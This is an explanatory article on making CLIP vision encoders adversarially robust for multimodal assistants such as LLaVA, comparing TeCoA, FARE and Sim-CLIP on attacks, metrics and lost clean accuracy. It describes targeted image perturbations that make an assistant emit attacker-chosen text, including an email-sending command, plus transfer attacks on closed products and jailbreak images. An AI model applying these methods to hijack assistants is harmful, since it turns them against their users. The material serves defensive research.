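# What adversarially robust vision encoders cost a multimodal assistant

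## What does the vision encoder do in an assistant, and why replace it with a robust one?

A vision-language assistant takes a picture and a question and answers in text. Most open ones consist of three neural networks in sequence. A vision encoder turns the picture into vectors (lists of numbers), a small projector translates those vectors into the form the language model takes as input, and the language model writes the answer. The encoder is often the image half of CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images so that a picture and a matching text have similar vectors.

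Someone who knows an image model of this kind can compute a change to a picture that is too small for a person to notice but makes the model fail. An assistant that uses such a model as its encoder has the same well-known weakness. One remedy is to replace the encoder with a version trained to resist such changes. This helps considerably, but the assistant then handles unaltered pictures less well.

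### One image through LLaVA-1.5

Most measurements of how much performance an assistant loses with a robust encoder use LLaVA-1.5, an open assistant from *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023). It connects a CLIP encoder to the language model Vicuna through a two-layer projector.

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a yellow train and asks what colour it is. The software first resizes the photograph to 336 × 336 pixels. The encoder divides it into a 24 × 24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 × 14 pixels, and gives each patch a vector. These vectors exchange information over the encoder's 24 layers, so the vector for a patch of yellow paint comes to include information about the train around it. LLaVA takes the vectors from the second-last layer, and the projector maps each one to a new vector of the size that the language model uses for a piece of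 a word. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes how the software joins these "visual tokens" to the vectors for the words of the question, and how the language model (32 layers in the 7-billion-parameter version) then continues the combined sequence one token at a time until it has an answer.

The language model receives the encoder's output, not the pixels. If that output doesn't distinguish a train from a bus, the rest of the assistant can only infer which it is from context.

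LLaVA-1.5 follows the two-stage training procedure that *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) used for the original LLaVA. The first stage trains only the projector, on pictures with captions. The second trains both the projector and the language model, on questions and instructions about pictures. The encoder's weights stay frozen throughout. For LLaVA-1.5, the two stages take about 6 and 20 hours on eight A100 graphics processors. By the end, the projector and the language model have been trained only on the vectors of one particular CLIP encoder and are fitted to them.

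The other assistant that recurs in this literature is OpenFlamingo, which Gao, Awadalla and colleagues built in *OpenFlamingo* (2023) as an open replication of DeepMind's Flamingo, in sizes from 3 to 9 billion parameters. A small module condenses the image's vectors to a fixed number, and extra layers inserted into a frozen language model let it use those vectors when processing text (cross-attention), instead of putting visual tokens into the text sequence. The vision encoder is the same CLIP ViT-L/14 that LLaVA uses, so one robust replacement can be used in both.

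Both assistants date from 2023 and are small by current standards, but their basic design is still in use. InternVL3.5, which *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) compares with LLaVA-1.5, takes larger images (448 × 448) and compresses the visual tokens to 256, but its architecture is otherwise similar. Most of the published numbers cannot establish whether the losses are the same size in such newer systems.

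### Perturbation, radius and adversarial training

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image's pixels, computed to make a model fail. The radius, written ε, limits the size of the change. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, and a radius of 4/255 lets the attacker move each value by at most 4 steps, so a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 116 to 124. The limit applies to each value separately, so the attacker can change all 338,688 values of a 336 × 336 image at once. The perturbed image $x+\delta$ must satisfy $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, where $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) judge perturbations at 2/255 completely imperceptible, while at 4/255 a user who looks closely might notice something.

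To find a good perturbation the attacker needs a number to push on. For an assistant this is the loss, which measures how improbable the model finds a given answer:

$$L(\theta; x, p, y) = -\sum_{t} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, p)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $p$ the question, $y$ the answer with tokens $y_t$, and $\theta$ the model's weights. An untargeted attack sets $y$ to the correct answer and searches for the perturbation that maximizes $L$, so that the model gives a different answer. A targeted attack sets $y$ to a sentence the attacker chooses and minimizes $L$, so that the model outputs that sentence. The search uses projected gradient descent. At each step, the attacker computes whether raising or lowering each pixel value helps the attack, moves every value slightly in the helpful direction, and pulls back any that have left the permitted range.

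Adversarial training uses the same search for defence. It trains the model on images that an attack has already perturbed:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{i} \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta; x_i + \delta_i, y_i)$$

The inner part finds, for each training image, the worst perturbation within the radius, or an approximation to it. The outer part adjusts the weights to make the loss small even under that perturbation. Every training step therefore includes an attack, and with ten attack steps per image, each update takes roughly eleven times the computation of ordinary training. The formula doesn't specify the loss $L$ or which weights may change, so developers can apply it to a whole assistant or to the encoder alone. The fine-tuning methods TeCoA and FARE apply it to the encoder alone, starting from a trained CLIP encoder. A superscript gives the training radius, so FARE⁴ means an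 encoder trained with FARE at 4/255.

Testing a model's robustness credibly requires a strong attack. In a white-box evaluation, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients through the encoder, the projector and the language model together. This is the hardest case for the defender and the usual standard, but the attack must also run for enough steps. Schlarmann and colleagues ran a targeted attack at 2/255 on LLaVA with its standard encoder. It succeeded in 59.3% of cases with 500 steps and in every case with 10,000, so stopping at 500 would have made an undefended model look partly robust.

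An attack's strength also depends on which captions it targets. COCO, a standard collection of photographs, has five human captions for each picture. An attack that targets only one of them is weaker than an attack that tries each in turn and then puts extra effort into the pictures where it has not yet succeeded. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, ran both kinds against the same LLaVA with a FARE⁴ encoder at 8/255, and its caption score was 48.6 under the single attack and 17.9 under the combined one. Even at the same radius, robust scores from two papers are therefore comparable only when the attacks match.

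A strong evaluation also assumes that the attacker knows the defence. Malik and colleagues found that adding random noise to each picture before encoding protects a standard LLaVA from many attacks. They do not call this a white-box defence, because the protection does not hold up against an attacker who fully adapts to the noise.

### What the swap buys

The clearest case for a robust encoder comes from the targeted attacks in *Robust CLIP*. Schlarmann and colleagues chose six sentences that an attacker might want an assistant to produce, including a false claim about vaccines, a link to click, an insult to the user, and a command that would make an assistant with email access send a message. They attacked 25 pictures for each sentence, 150 attacks in all, and ran each attack for 10,000 steps. An attack counted as a success only if the assistant's output contained the exact sentence.

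In runs that differed only in the vision encoder, LLaVA with the standard CLIP encoder produced the attacker's sentence in 100% of cases at a radius of 4/255. With TeCoA⁴ or FARE⁴, it did so in 0%. With encoders trained at the smaller radius of 2/255, the rate was 3.3% for TeCoA² and 2.0% for FARE².

This effect is large and hard to explain away, but it has two limits. First, the test counts an attack as successful only if the assistant outputs the exact target sentence. When a photograph of a yellow train was perturbed to produce "Sell your stocks. Financial markets are crashing", the assistant with standard CLIP output those words. With TeCoA⁴, it described the same perturbed picture as a yellow bus at a gas station, so the attack counted as a failure even though the answer was wrong. Second, the protection weakens at larger perturbation radii. Malik and colleagues ran targeted attacks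 with three sentences on an assistant that used their own version of the FARE⁴ encoder. The assistant partly resisted at lower radii, but the attacks largely succeeded again at 8/255, twice the radius used to train the encoder.

There is also good evidence that the encoder is the right part to replace. Schlarmann and colleagues perturbed COCO pictures to fool OpenFlamingo and showed them to LLaVA, which has a different language model and a different connection between image and text but also uses CLIP. LLaVA's caption score fell from 115.5 to 25.5. Pictures perturbed to fool LLaVA lowered OpenFlamingo's score from 79.7 to 8.3. Malik and colleagues found that pictures perturbed at 4/255 against LLaVA with standard CLIP hardly affected a LLaVA with the same language model and a FARE⁴ encoder, which scored 117.4 on them and 117.9 on the clean ones. An attacker can therefore target a closed product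 by preparing pictures on any open model with the same encoder, and changing the product's encoder blocks that route.

Jailbreak images, which are meant to get an assistant to comply with harmful requests, also succeeded less often against assistants with robust encoders, although Schlarmann and colleagues call that test preliminary.

### How the scores work

Most of the evidence on what an assistant loses in the swap comes from four measures, and a ten-point drop means something different in each.

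**Zero-shot accuracy** tests the encoder without a language model. To sort pictures of animals, the tester writes a text for every class ("a photo of a cat", "a photo of a dog"), runs the texts through CLIP's text half, and assigns each picture to the class whose text vector is closest in direction to the picture's vector. If the similarity is 0.27 for cat and 0.22 for dog, the prediction is cat. The score is the share of pictures classified correctly. It is called "zero-shot" because nobody trained the encoder specifically on those classes. TeCoA and FARE both fine-tune the encoder on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, so Schlarmann and colleagues leave it out of their average over 13 other datasets.

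**CIDEr** scores captions. It compares the assistant's caption with several human ones by counting shared words and phrases of up to four words, and it gives more weight to phrases that are rare across the whole dataset. For phrases of length $n$, let $g^n(c)$ be the list of weighted counts for a caption $c$. The score against $m$ human captions $s_1, \dots, s_m$ is

$$\text{CIDEr}_n = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{g^n(c)\cdot g^n(s_j)}{\|g^n(c)\|\,\|g^n(s_j)\|}$$

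and the final figure averages over the four lengths. Take the train again, and suppose the human captions all mention a yellow train on tracks. "A yellow train on the tracks" shares long and fairly rare phrases with them and scores high. "A yellow bus at a gas station" shares "a", which is worth almost nothing because nearly every caption contains it, and "yellow", which is worth a little. The scale is conventional and the numbers often pass 100, so they are not percentages. The measure also rewards wording: a correct caption in unusual words loses points. Papers report CIDEr mostly on COCO and on Flickr30k, a second set of captioned photographs.

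**VQA accuracy** compares short answers to questions about pictures with the answers ten people gave to the same questions. Under the usual simplified rule, an answer gets full marks if at least three people gave it, two thirds if two did, and one third if one did. If eight people called a shirt "blue" and two called it "navy", then "blue" scores 1, "navy" scores 0.67 and "green" scores 0. The match is literal, so "the man is wearing a blue shirt" scores 0, which is why Liu and colleagues added an instruction to LLaVA-1.5's prompts to answer with a single word or phrase. VQAv2 asks general questions, OKVQA needs outside knowledge, VizWiz uses questions from visually impaired people, and TextVQA asks about writing in the picture. Some TextVQA evaluations also give the assistant the output of a separate text-recognition program, which doesn't depend on the vision encoder. This probably explains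 part of the gap between the TextVQA score of 58.2 that Liu and colleagues report for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 and the 37.1 in *Robust CLIP*.

**POPE** measures hallucination, the tendency to report objects that are not there. It asks yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a knife in the image?" in three sets. The absent objects are random in the first set and common ones in the second. In the third, the adversarial set, they are things that usually appear alongside what the picture does show. The usual summary is the F1 score, which combines precision (of all the "yes" answers, how many were right) with recall (of all the objects present, how many got a "yes"):

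$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A lower F1 score does not by itself show whether an assistant reports absent objects or misses present ones. For example, two assistants might each answer ten questions, five about objects that are present and five about objects that are not. The first says "yes" to all five present objects and to two absent ones, so its precision is 5/7, its recall is 1, and its F1 is 0.83. The second says "yes" to three present objects and no absent ones, so its precision is 1, its recall is 3/5, and its F1 is 0.75. The second scores worse even though it invented nothing. Both errors occur in practice. In the examples that Schlarmann and colleagues print, LLaVA with TeCoA⁴ answers "no" when asked about people who are clearly visible, and with all three encoders, including standard CLIP, LLaVA reports a knife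 that is not there. They count both errors as hallucination, although in the everyday sense only the knife is one.

Attacking an assistant takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually do it on only a sample of images. Schlarmann and colleagues measure robust performance on 500 random images per dataset and clean performance on all available images.

### Drop-in swaps and retrained assistants

A developer can put a robust encoder into an assistant in two ways, and published figures mix them. In a drop-in swap, the developer replaces the encoder and leaves the projector and the language model unchanged. Schlarmann and colleagues do this. Its appeal is that only the encoder needs training, and their fine-tuning takes about 0.2% of the computation used to train the original CLIP. The alternative is to retrain the projector and the language model around the new encoder, which for LLaVA-1.5 means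 the two-stage run of about 26 hours.

The two procedures measure different losses. After a drop-in swap, the assistant performs worse because the new encoder no longer picks up some information and because the old projector receives vectors unlike those it was trained on. Retraining can correct this mismatch but cannot recover information the encoder has discarded.

The clean COCO caption scores for the FARE⁴ encoder show how much the setting can matter.

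| Assistant (LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters) | Standard CLIP | FARE⁴ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schlarmann and colleagues, drop-in swap | 115.5 | 102.4 | 13.1 |
| Malik and colleagues, light tuning of the language model | 121.3 | 108.7 | 12.6 |
| Malik and colleagues, full tuning of the language model | 126.5 | 117.9 | 8.6 |

"Light tuning" here is LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the language model's own weights unchanged. The assistant with the most thorough retraining lost the least, as one would expect if mismatch causes part of the damage. But the rows are not directly comparable, because Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned their encoder on 224 × 224 images, Malik and colleagues used 336 × 336, the size LLaVA uses, and the test images differ too. These differences may be part of why even standard CLIP scores differently in each row. It is also unclear how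 the assistant in the middle row was trained, because Malik and colleagues describe their FARE⁴ assistant in one place as a plug-and-play baseline and in another as the product of standard two-stage training. The loss within a row is more informative than any comparison of scores between rows.

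## How is a standard encoder made robust by fine-tuning?

Adversarial training needs a target output for each perturbed picture. For an ordinary image classifier, the target is the picture's label. A CLIP encoder outputs a vector, so fine-tuning it requires choosing which vector to use as the target. TeCoA, FARE and Sim-CLIP use different targets, and the choice largely determines how much of the original encoder's behaviour remains.

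Using the label directly works badly. In *Understanding and Benchmarking Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Foundation Models*, Mao, Geng and colleagues (2023) report that an undefended ViT-B/32, a small CLIP encoder, correctly classified 64.6% of ordinary pictures and 6.6% under attack. Standard adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to only 10.6% and cut accuracy on ordinary pictures to 18.5%. They call this a catch-22 because the encoder is easy to fool without adversarial training, but the training removes most of its ability to recognise classes outside the training set.

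Mao and Yang (2023), in *Trustworthy Foundation Models via Integrating Context*, argue that the "one-hot" labels used in traditional training keep an encoder's robustness from carrying over to new classes. A one-hot label marks one position in a list of classes and puts zeros everywhere else, so it doesn't show that a tabby cat is more like a lynx than like a bus.

### TeCoA: class names as targets

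TeCoA, short for text-guided contrastive adversarial training, uses the name of the class instead of its position in a list. Mao, Geng and colleagues introduced it in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (2022). It turns CLIP's own zero-shot classifier into a training objective, in three steps:

1. CLIP's text half encodes a phrase such as "a photo of a cat" for each of ImageNet's 1,000 class names. These text vectors stay fixed throughout.
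2. For each training picture, projected gradient descent searches within the radius for the perturbation that makes the picture's vector match its own class name worst, relative to the other 999.
3. The optimizer adjusts the image encoder's weights so that the perturbed picture matches its own class name again.

Write $\phi(x)$ for the image encoder's vector, $\psi(t_k)$ for the text vector of class $k$, and $f_k(x) = \cos(\phi(x), \psi(t_k))$ for their similarity. The loss for a picture $x$ with label $y$ is

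$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}(x, y) = -\log \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)}}$$

and training minimizes its value at the worst perturbation, as in any adversarial training. The formula omits a temperature, a small number by which CLIP's own training loss divides every cosine. With a temperature of 0.01 and only two classes, a cat picture with similarity 0.27 to "cat" and 0.22 to "dog" gets a probability of 0.993 for cat and a loss of 0.007. If a perturbation changes the similarities to 0.23 and 0.26, the probability falls to 0.047 and the loss rises to 3.05. The weight update then works against that change.

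TeCoA had 56.0% clean accuracy and 38.2% accuracy under attack on the benchmark where standard adversarial training left clean accuracy at 18.5%. A variant that keeps the encoder's weights fixed and trains an extra input, called a "visual prompt", did somewhat worse, with 53.0% clean accuracy and 32.0% under attack.

Mao and colleagues trained at a radius of 1/255, with two attack steps per picture and ten passes over ImageNet (epochs). They did not train ViT-L/14, the larger encoder in LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, so Schlarmann and colleagues trained the TeCoA² and TeCoA⁴ encoders that they put into assistants themselves. Because they were also proposing the competing method, a reader might suspect that they trained these baselines carelessly. They checked for this on ViT-B/32 at 1/255. Their version of TeCoA, with ten attack steps and two epochs, averaged 53.1% clean accuracy on the zero-shot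 datasets, against 50.3% for the original, and both had 38.2% accuracy under attack at that radius. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) adopted the revised settings for its TeCoA baseline. TeCoA's weaknesses in these comparisons therefore probably come from its objective rather than careless training.

### What TeCoA's loss leaves free

Schlarmann and colleagues point out that the loss depends on a picture only through its similarities to ImageNet's class names. ImageNet has a class for sports cars but none for particular models, so fine-tuning can erase everything that separates one sports car from another without raising the loss. Erasing those differences can even lower the loss, because pictures that lie closer to "sports car" and further from everything else are harder to perturb into another class. TeCoA² is more accurate than standard CLIP on ImageNet but less accurate on all 13 of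 the other datasets.

The other fault is that TeCoA's loss ignores the length of the vectors, because it uses cosine similarity, which measures only the angle between them. Suppose a picture's vector is (3, 4), which has length 5, and a text vector points along the first axis. Their cosine is 3/5 = 0.6. If fine-tuning doubles the picture's vector to (6, 8), the cosine is still 6/10 = 0.6 and TeCoA's loss is unchanged, but the projector receives numbers twice as large. Suppose one unit in the projector adds its two inputs, subtracts 10 and passes on only positive results. (LLaVA-1.5's projector uses a smooth version of this rule.) The unit outputs 0 for (3, 4) and 4 for (6, 8), so the language model gets a different input for the same picture.

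A vector's length also carries information. Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, found that the COCO captions with the longest vectors are odd ones, such as "I am not sure what this image is".

Schlarmann and colleagues note that retraining the projector could fix the mismatch in length, but they see no easy fix for the narrow set of labels.

### FARE: the original encoder as target

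FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings) does without text altogether. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, $\phi_{\text{org}}$, and trains a second copy, $\phi$, to give a perturbed picture the vector that the original gives the clean one:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2^2$$

The frozen copy first computes a target vector for each image. The attack then searches for the perturbation that moves the trained copy's output furthest from that target, and the optimizer updates the trained copy to reduce that distance. The method needs no labels, so any collection of images would work. Schlarmann and colleagues used ImageNet to keep their results comparable with TeCoA's.

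The target fixes the vector's length as well as its direction. In the example above, doubling (3, 4) to (6, 8) gives a loss of 3² + 4² = 25. The target also includes whatever the original encoder represented about the picture, even if no ImageNet class covers it. The maximum includes the case of no perturbation, so the loss is at least the squared distance between the new and old vectors for the clean picture. If the loss reached zero, the two encoders would give the same output on clean pictures, and the rest of the assistant could not distinguish them by that vector.

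*Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), which argues that CLIP's text encoder also needs protection, describes FARE as losing minimal clean performance inside assistants. That description fits FARE² but is too favorable to FARE⁴, which lowered LLaVA's CIDEr score on COCO by 13 points. Many later methods start from the TeCoA and FARE objectives or combine them. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains a TeCoA encoder and a FARE encoder side by side, and *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses CLIP's text encoder to limit the image encoder's drift.

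### The theorem and the distances actually measured

FARE's loss contains no text, yet zero-shot classification depends on similarities between pictures and texts. Schlarmann and colleagues connect the two with a theorem. For any picture $x$ and any text $t$,

$$|\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t)) - \cos(\phi_{\text{org}}(x),\psi(t))| \le \min\left(\frac{2}{\|\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2}, \frac{2}{\|\phi(x)\|_2}\right)\|\phi(x)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2$$

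The bound holds because a cosine depends only on directions. It therefore can't change by more than the distance between the two image vectors after both are scaled to length 1. That distance comes from the shift itself and from the difference in length between the vectors, which is never larger than the shift. Each contributes at most the shift divided by the length, which gives the factor of 2.

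If the original vector has length 10 and the shift is 1, the similarity to any text, including texts not used in training, changes by at most 2/10 × 1 = 0.2. That length is realistic for ViT-B/32, since Levi and Gilboa's statistics imply an average of about 10.

A change of 0.2 is still large for CLIP. With similarities of 0.27 for cat and 0.22 for dog, it would be more than enough to reverse the answer. The theorem guarantees the answer only if neither similarity can change by as much as 0.025, which for a vector of length 10 means a shift below 0.125. The bound is somewhat pessimistic, because a shift of 1 turns a vector of that length by at most about 6 degrees and changes a similarity by at most about 0.1, but even that change could reverse the answer.

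Schlarmann and colleagues measured the size of the shifts for ViT-L/14 on 500 ImageNet validation pictures, using a 100-step attack to produce the perturbed ones. The numbers are average squared distances from the original encoder's vector for the clean picture.

| Encoder | Clean pictures | Pictures perturbed at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 0.0 | 903.8 |
| TeCoA² | 236.9 | 301.9 |
| FARE² | 32.7 | 103.9 |
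| TeCoA⁴ | 292.7 | 335.0 |
| FARE⁴ | 47.6 | 81.9 |

FARE's loss therefore stays well above zero. The square root of 32.7 is 5.7, so FARE² typically shifts the vector of an unperturbed picture by between 5 and 6, and FARE⁴ by almost 7. With a shift of 5.7 and a vector length of 10, the theorem allows a similarity to change by 1.1. ViT-L/14 may produce longer vectors, but even at length 20 the bound is 0.57, more than ten times the gap between cat and dog. At these distances the theorem guarantees almost nothing about individual predictions. It gives a reason to aim for a small FARE loss, but tests are needed to show that FARE keeps most of CLIP's abilities.

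FARE was bound to win this comparison, since the measure is its own training loss. More surprisingly, the table also shows that TeCoA² moves the vectors of untouched photographs by 236.9 on average, and that an attack adds only 65 to that distance. TeCoA's output is therefore stable under attack but far from the output that LLaVA's projector was trained on.

### One token out of hundreds

So far, "the vector" has meant the single vector per picture that CLIP compares with texts. CLIP's image encoder computes it from the class token, an extra vector that passes through all the layers alongside the patch vectors and gathers information from them. FARE's loss covers only the class token, as Schlarmann and colleagues note in their appendix. The theorem and the distances in the table also cover only the class token. Assistants such as LLaVA use the patch vectors instead.

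This weakens the theoretical case for a drop-in swap. Even if FARE's loss were zero, the patch vectors could still differ from the original ones, and the projector would then receive unfamiliar input. The loss affects the patch vectors only indirectly, through the layers that also compute the class token. The argument about vector length also applies strictly to the class token, and neither TeCoA nor FARE directly controls the length of the vectors that LLaVA's projector receives. FARE probably does better inside LLaVA because staying close to the original class token requires smaller changes to the shared layers, but none of these measurements tests that explanation.

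Schlarmann and colleagues tried a loss over all tokens in early experiments but dropped it because it needed more memory and computation and brought no improvement.

The attack used in training disturbs the class token, but attacks on the patch vectors can harm an assistant more. In *VEAttack*, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the two on LLaVA with standard CLIP at 2/255. Attacking the class token lowered the COCO caption score from 115.5 to 43.6, and attacking the patch vectors lowered it to 10.8. Training against class-token attacks still gives at least partial protection against patch-vector attacks. Under a patch-vector attack at 8/255, twice the training radius, LLaVA scored 3.7 with standard CLIP, 25.3 with TeCoA⁴ and 48.6 with FARE⁴.

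### Sim-CLIP compares the encoder with itself

In *Sim-CLIP*, Hossain and Imteaj (2024) object to FARE's use of squared distance. They argue that distances between points become nearly uniform in spaces with hundreds of dimensions, so the distance between a picture and its perturbed version may be close to the distance between two unrelated pictures. They propose comparing directions instead.

Their method is "Siamese", meaning that two versions of a picture go through the same encoder with the same weights. An attack produces the perturbed version, the encoder turns the clean picture into $R_c$ and the perturbed one into $R_p$, and training increases the cosine between them:

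$$L_{\text{Sim-CLIP}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\cos\big(R_p, \text{sg}(R_c)\big) + \cos\big(R_c, \text{sg}(R_p)\big)\Big]$$

Here sg stands for "stop-gradient", which means that the optimizer treats the vector inside it as a constant. In each half of the formula, only one vector can move towards the other. This guards against the encoder collapsing to the same vector for every picture. Such an encoder would be useless, yet it would get the best possible score, a cosine of 1 everywhere. Earlier methods prevented this collapse with very large batches or an additional, slowly updated copy of the encoder, both of which need more memory.

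Sim-CLIP's cosine is closer to FARE's squared distance than the argument suggests, because for vectors scaled to length 1 the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine. The worry about uniform distances also seems misplaced, because FARE only pulls each perturbed picture towards its own target and never has to tell near pictures from far ones. Schlarmann and colleagues did not try the cosine, but when they replaced the squared distance with the sum of absolute differences on ViT-B/32, clean zero-shot accuracy stayed at 48.6% and robust accuracy at 4/255 stayed at 21.9%.

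A more important difference is that Sim-CLIP has no frozen copy of the original encoder. FARE uses the original encoder's output as its target. In Sim-CLIP both vectors come from the encoder being trained, so they can drift away from the original together without raising the loss. The loss also ignores the vectors' length, a fault that Schlarmann and colleagues found in TeCoA. Sim-CLIP stays near the original because it starts there and its training is short and gentle. Hossain and Imteaj report slightly better captions on clean pictures with Sim-CLIP² than with standard CLIP, although one would expect the lack of a frozen target to hurt when the encoder is swapped in without retraining the rest of the assistant.

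The paper presents the method as unsupervised, trained without ImageNet's labels, but its formula for the perturbation step uses the picture's true label and a classification loss. This leaves it unclear how the perturbations were computed during training, which affects what the encoder learns to resist.

### Cost

All three methods take much less compute than training CLIP from scratch. Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned for two epochs on ImageNet, with ten attack steps per image, and Hossain and Imteaj used the same schedule.

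The 0.2% figure for fine-tuning's share of CLIP's original training compute can be reproduced with simple arithmetic. CLIP trained for 32 epochs on 400 million images, which is 12.8 billion passes of an image through the encoder. FARE fine-tunes for two epochs on ImageNet's 1.28 million images, which at eleven passes per image is about 28 million passes, or 0.22% of CLIP's total. This count leaves out CLIP's text encoder and the extra pass through FARE's frozen copy, but neither changes the result much.

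Schlarmann and colleagues used ten attack steps per image to make up for their short training schedule, whereas robust classifiers that train on ImageNet for 300 epochs need only two or three. They also kept the learning rate (the step size of the weight updates) small to preserve CLIP's general abilities. On ViT-B/32, a tenfold larger learning rate raised FARE⁴'s robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 from 14.8% to 20.2%, but lowered its clean accuracy on the other datasets from 48.6% to 44.4%. So some of the clean performance that FARE keeps comes from the training settings rather than the loss.

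### The radius as a control

The training radius is the main control over the balance between clean and robust performance. A larger radius makes the encoder resist stronger perturbations but also ignore more of what is in the picture.

Two photographs of the same sign might be identical except that one has faint lettering, 6 steps brighter than the background on the scale of 0 to 255. A picture with the lettering at half strength differs from each of them by at most 3 steps, so at a training radius of 4/255 it counts as a perturbed version of both. FARE's loss could be zero for both photographs only if the encoder gave this picture two different vectors, one with lettering and one without. The encoder gives each picture only one vector, so the best it can do is a compromise that blurs the distinction. At 2/255 the encoder can keep the photographs apart, because they differ by 6 steps and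 no picture is within 2 steps of both. The same reasoning applies to any faint detail, and it is one reason FARE's loss can't reach zero on all possible pictures. TeCoA avoids the conflict when both photographs have the same label, but only because it doesn't require the encoder to keep the lettering.

The measured distances fit this account. FARE² stays closer to the original encoder than FARE⁴ does on clean pictures (32.7 against 47.6), but FARE⁴ stays closer under attack at 4/255 (81.9 against 103.9). LLaVA's COCO caption scores follow the same pattern. They are higher with FARE² on clean pictures (109.9 against 102.4) and higher with FARE⁴ under attack at 4/255 (40.9 against 31.0).

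Schlarmann and colleagues suggest the smaller radius for users who care most about clean performance, because it still gives some robustness at 4/255. An even smaller radius loses most of that robustness. When they trained FARE on ViT-B/32 at 1/255, it kept 60.5% clean zero-shot accuracy, close to the 64.1% of standard CLIP, but only 2.9% under attack at 4/255. The same network trained at 4/255 had 48.6% clean accuracy and 21.9% under attack.

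## What does the encoder itself lose?

Any loss in zero-shot accuracy comes from the encoder alone. Schlarmann and colleagues tested the standard CLIP ViT-L/14 and its four fine-tuned versions on 13 datasets other than ImageNet. On clean images, standard CLIP averaged 73.1% accuracy, FARE² 67.0%, FARE⁴ 61.1%, TeCoA² 60.0% and TeCoA⁴ 54.2%.

Under attack at 4/255, standard CLIP gets every picture wrong, while average accuracy is 32.4% for FARE⁴, 31.9% for TeCoA⁴, 27.0% for TeCoA² and 20.5% for FARE². FARE⁴ beats TeCoA² both on clean pictures and under attack. Choosing between FARE² and TeCoA² is harder, because FARE² is 7 points better on clean pictures and 6.5 points worse under attack at 4/255. At 2/255 they are about equal (43.1% and 43.6%).

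### Which abilities suffer most

The averages hide large differences between datasets. The table below shows clean accuracy on some of them. The last two rows come from *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025), which tested the same encoders on two collections of difficult photographs.

| Test set | Standard CLIP | FARE² | FARE⁴ | TeCoA² | TeCoA⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.9 | 74.2 | 70.4 | 80.2 | 75.2 |
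| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 59.6 | 59.7 | 56.7 | 58.4 | 54.2 |
| CalTech (everyday objects) | 83.3 | 84.8 | 84.7 | 80.7 | 78.4 |
| Cars (car models) | 77.9 | 70.5 | 63.8 | 50.1 | 37.9 |
| FGVC (aircraft models) | 31.8 | 26.7 | 22.0 | 14.0 | 11.8 |
| Flowers (species) | 79.2 | 70.6 | 58.1 | 51.8 | 38.4 |
| EuroSAT (satellite pictures) | 62.6 | 25.4 | 18.3 | 26.1 | 22.5 |
| ImageNet-A | 70.8 | 40.6 | 23.7 | 32.5 | 19.8 |
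| ObjectNet | 68.9 | 53.4 | 43.9 | 47.6 | 39.6 |

The worst case is EuroSAT, where the encoder sorts satellite pictures into ten kinds of land use. FARE⁴ gets 18.3% right, compared with 10% for random guessing. EuroSAT accounts for nearly half of FARE²'s drop in the 13-dataset average. On the other 12 datasets, FARE² loses an average of 3.3 points and FARE⁴ loses about 9. FARE also loses its advantage over TeCoA on EuroSAT, where each TeCoA encoder scores higher than the FARE encoder trained at the same radius.

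TeCoA loses accuracy on cars, aircraft and flowers, as its training objective would lead one to expect. On car models, TeCoA² loses 28 points and FARE² loses 7. Both encoders were trained on the same pictures at the same radius, so the difference comes from the training target. FARE's target protects fine distinctions only in part, since FARE⁴ still loses 14 points on cars and 21 on flowers.

The robust encoders lose little accuracy on everyday objects and drawings. Both FARE encoders are slightly better than standard CLIP on CalTech, and FARE² matches it on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings of ImageNet's classes. Drawings have outlines but little texture, so these results fit the idea that the robust encoders keep shapes and lose fine surface detail.

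PCAM, one of the 13 datasets, can't show much of a loss because standard CLIP gets only 52.0% on it, and guessing gets 50%. The task is to tell whether a patch of tissue contains a tumour.

### Same classes, harder photographs

TeCoA² is the only encoder in the table that clearly improves on ImageNet, gaining 5.3 points on pictures held out from training. Wang and colleagues also tested on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs for the same 1,000 classes, collected to match the original. TeCoA² scores 70.5% there and standard CLIP scores 69.8%, so most of the gain disappears on the newer pictures.

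ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unmodified photographs of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, chosen because an older image classifier got them wrong. ObjectNet has 50,000 photographs of household objects in unusual positions, angles and places, and 113 of its 313 classes are also ImageNet classes. TeCoA² loses 38 points on ImageNet-A and FARE⁴ loses 47. TeCoA can't have forgotten these class names, since it trained on all of them. The encoders became worse at recognising the same things in less typical pictures.

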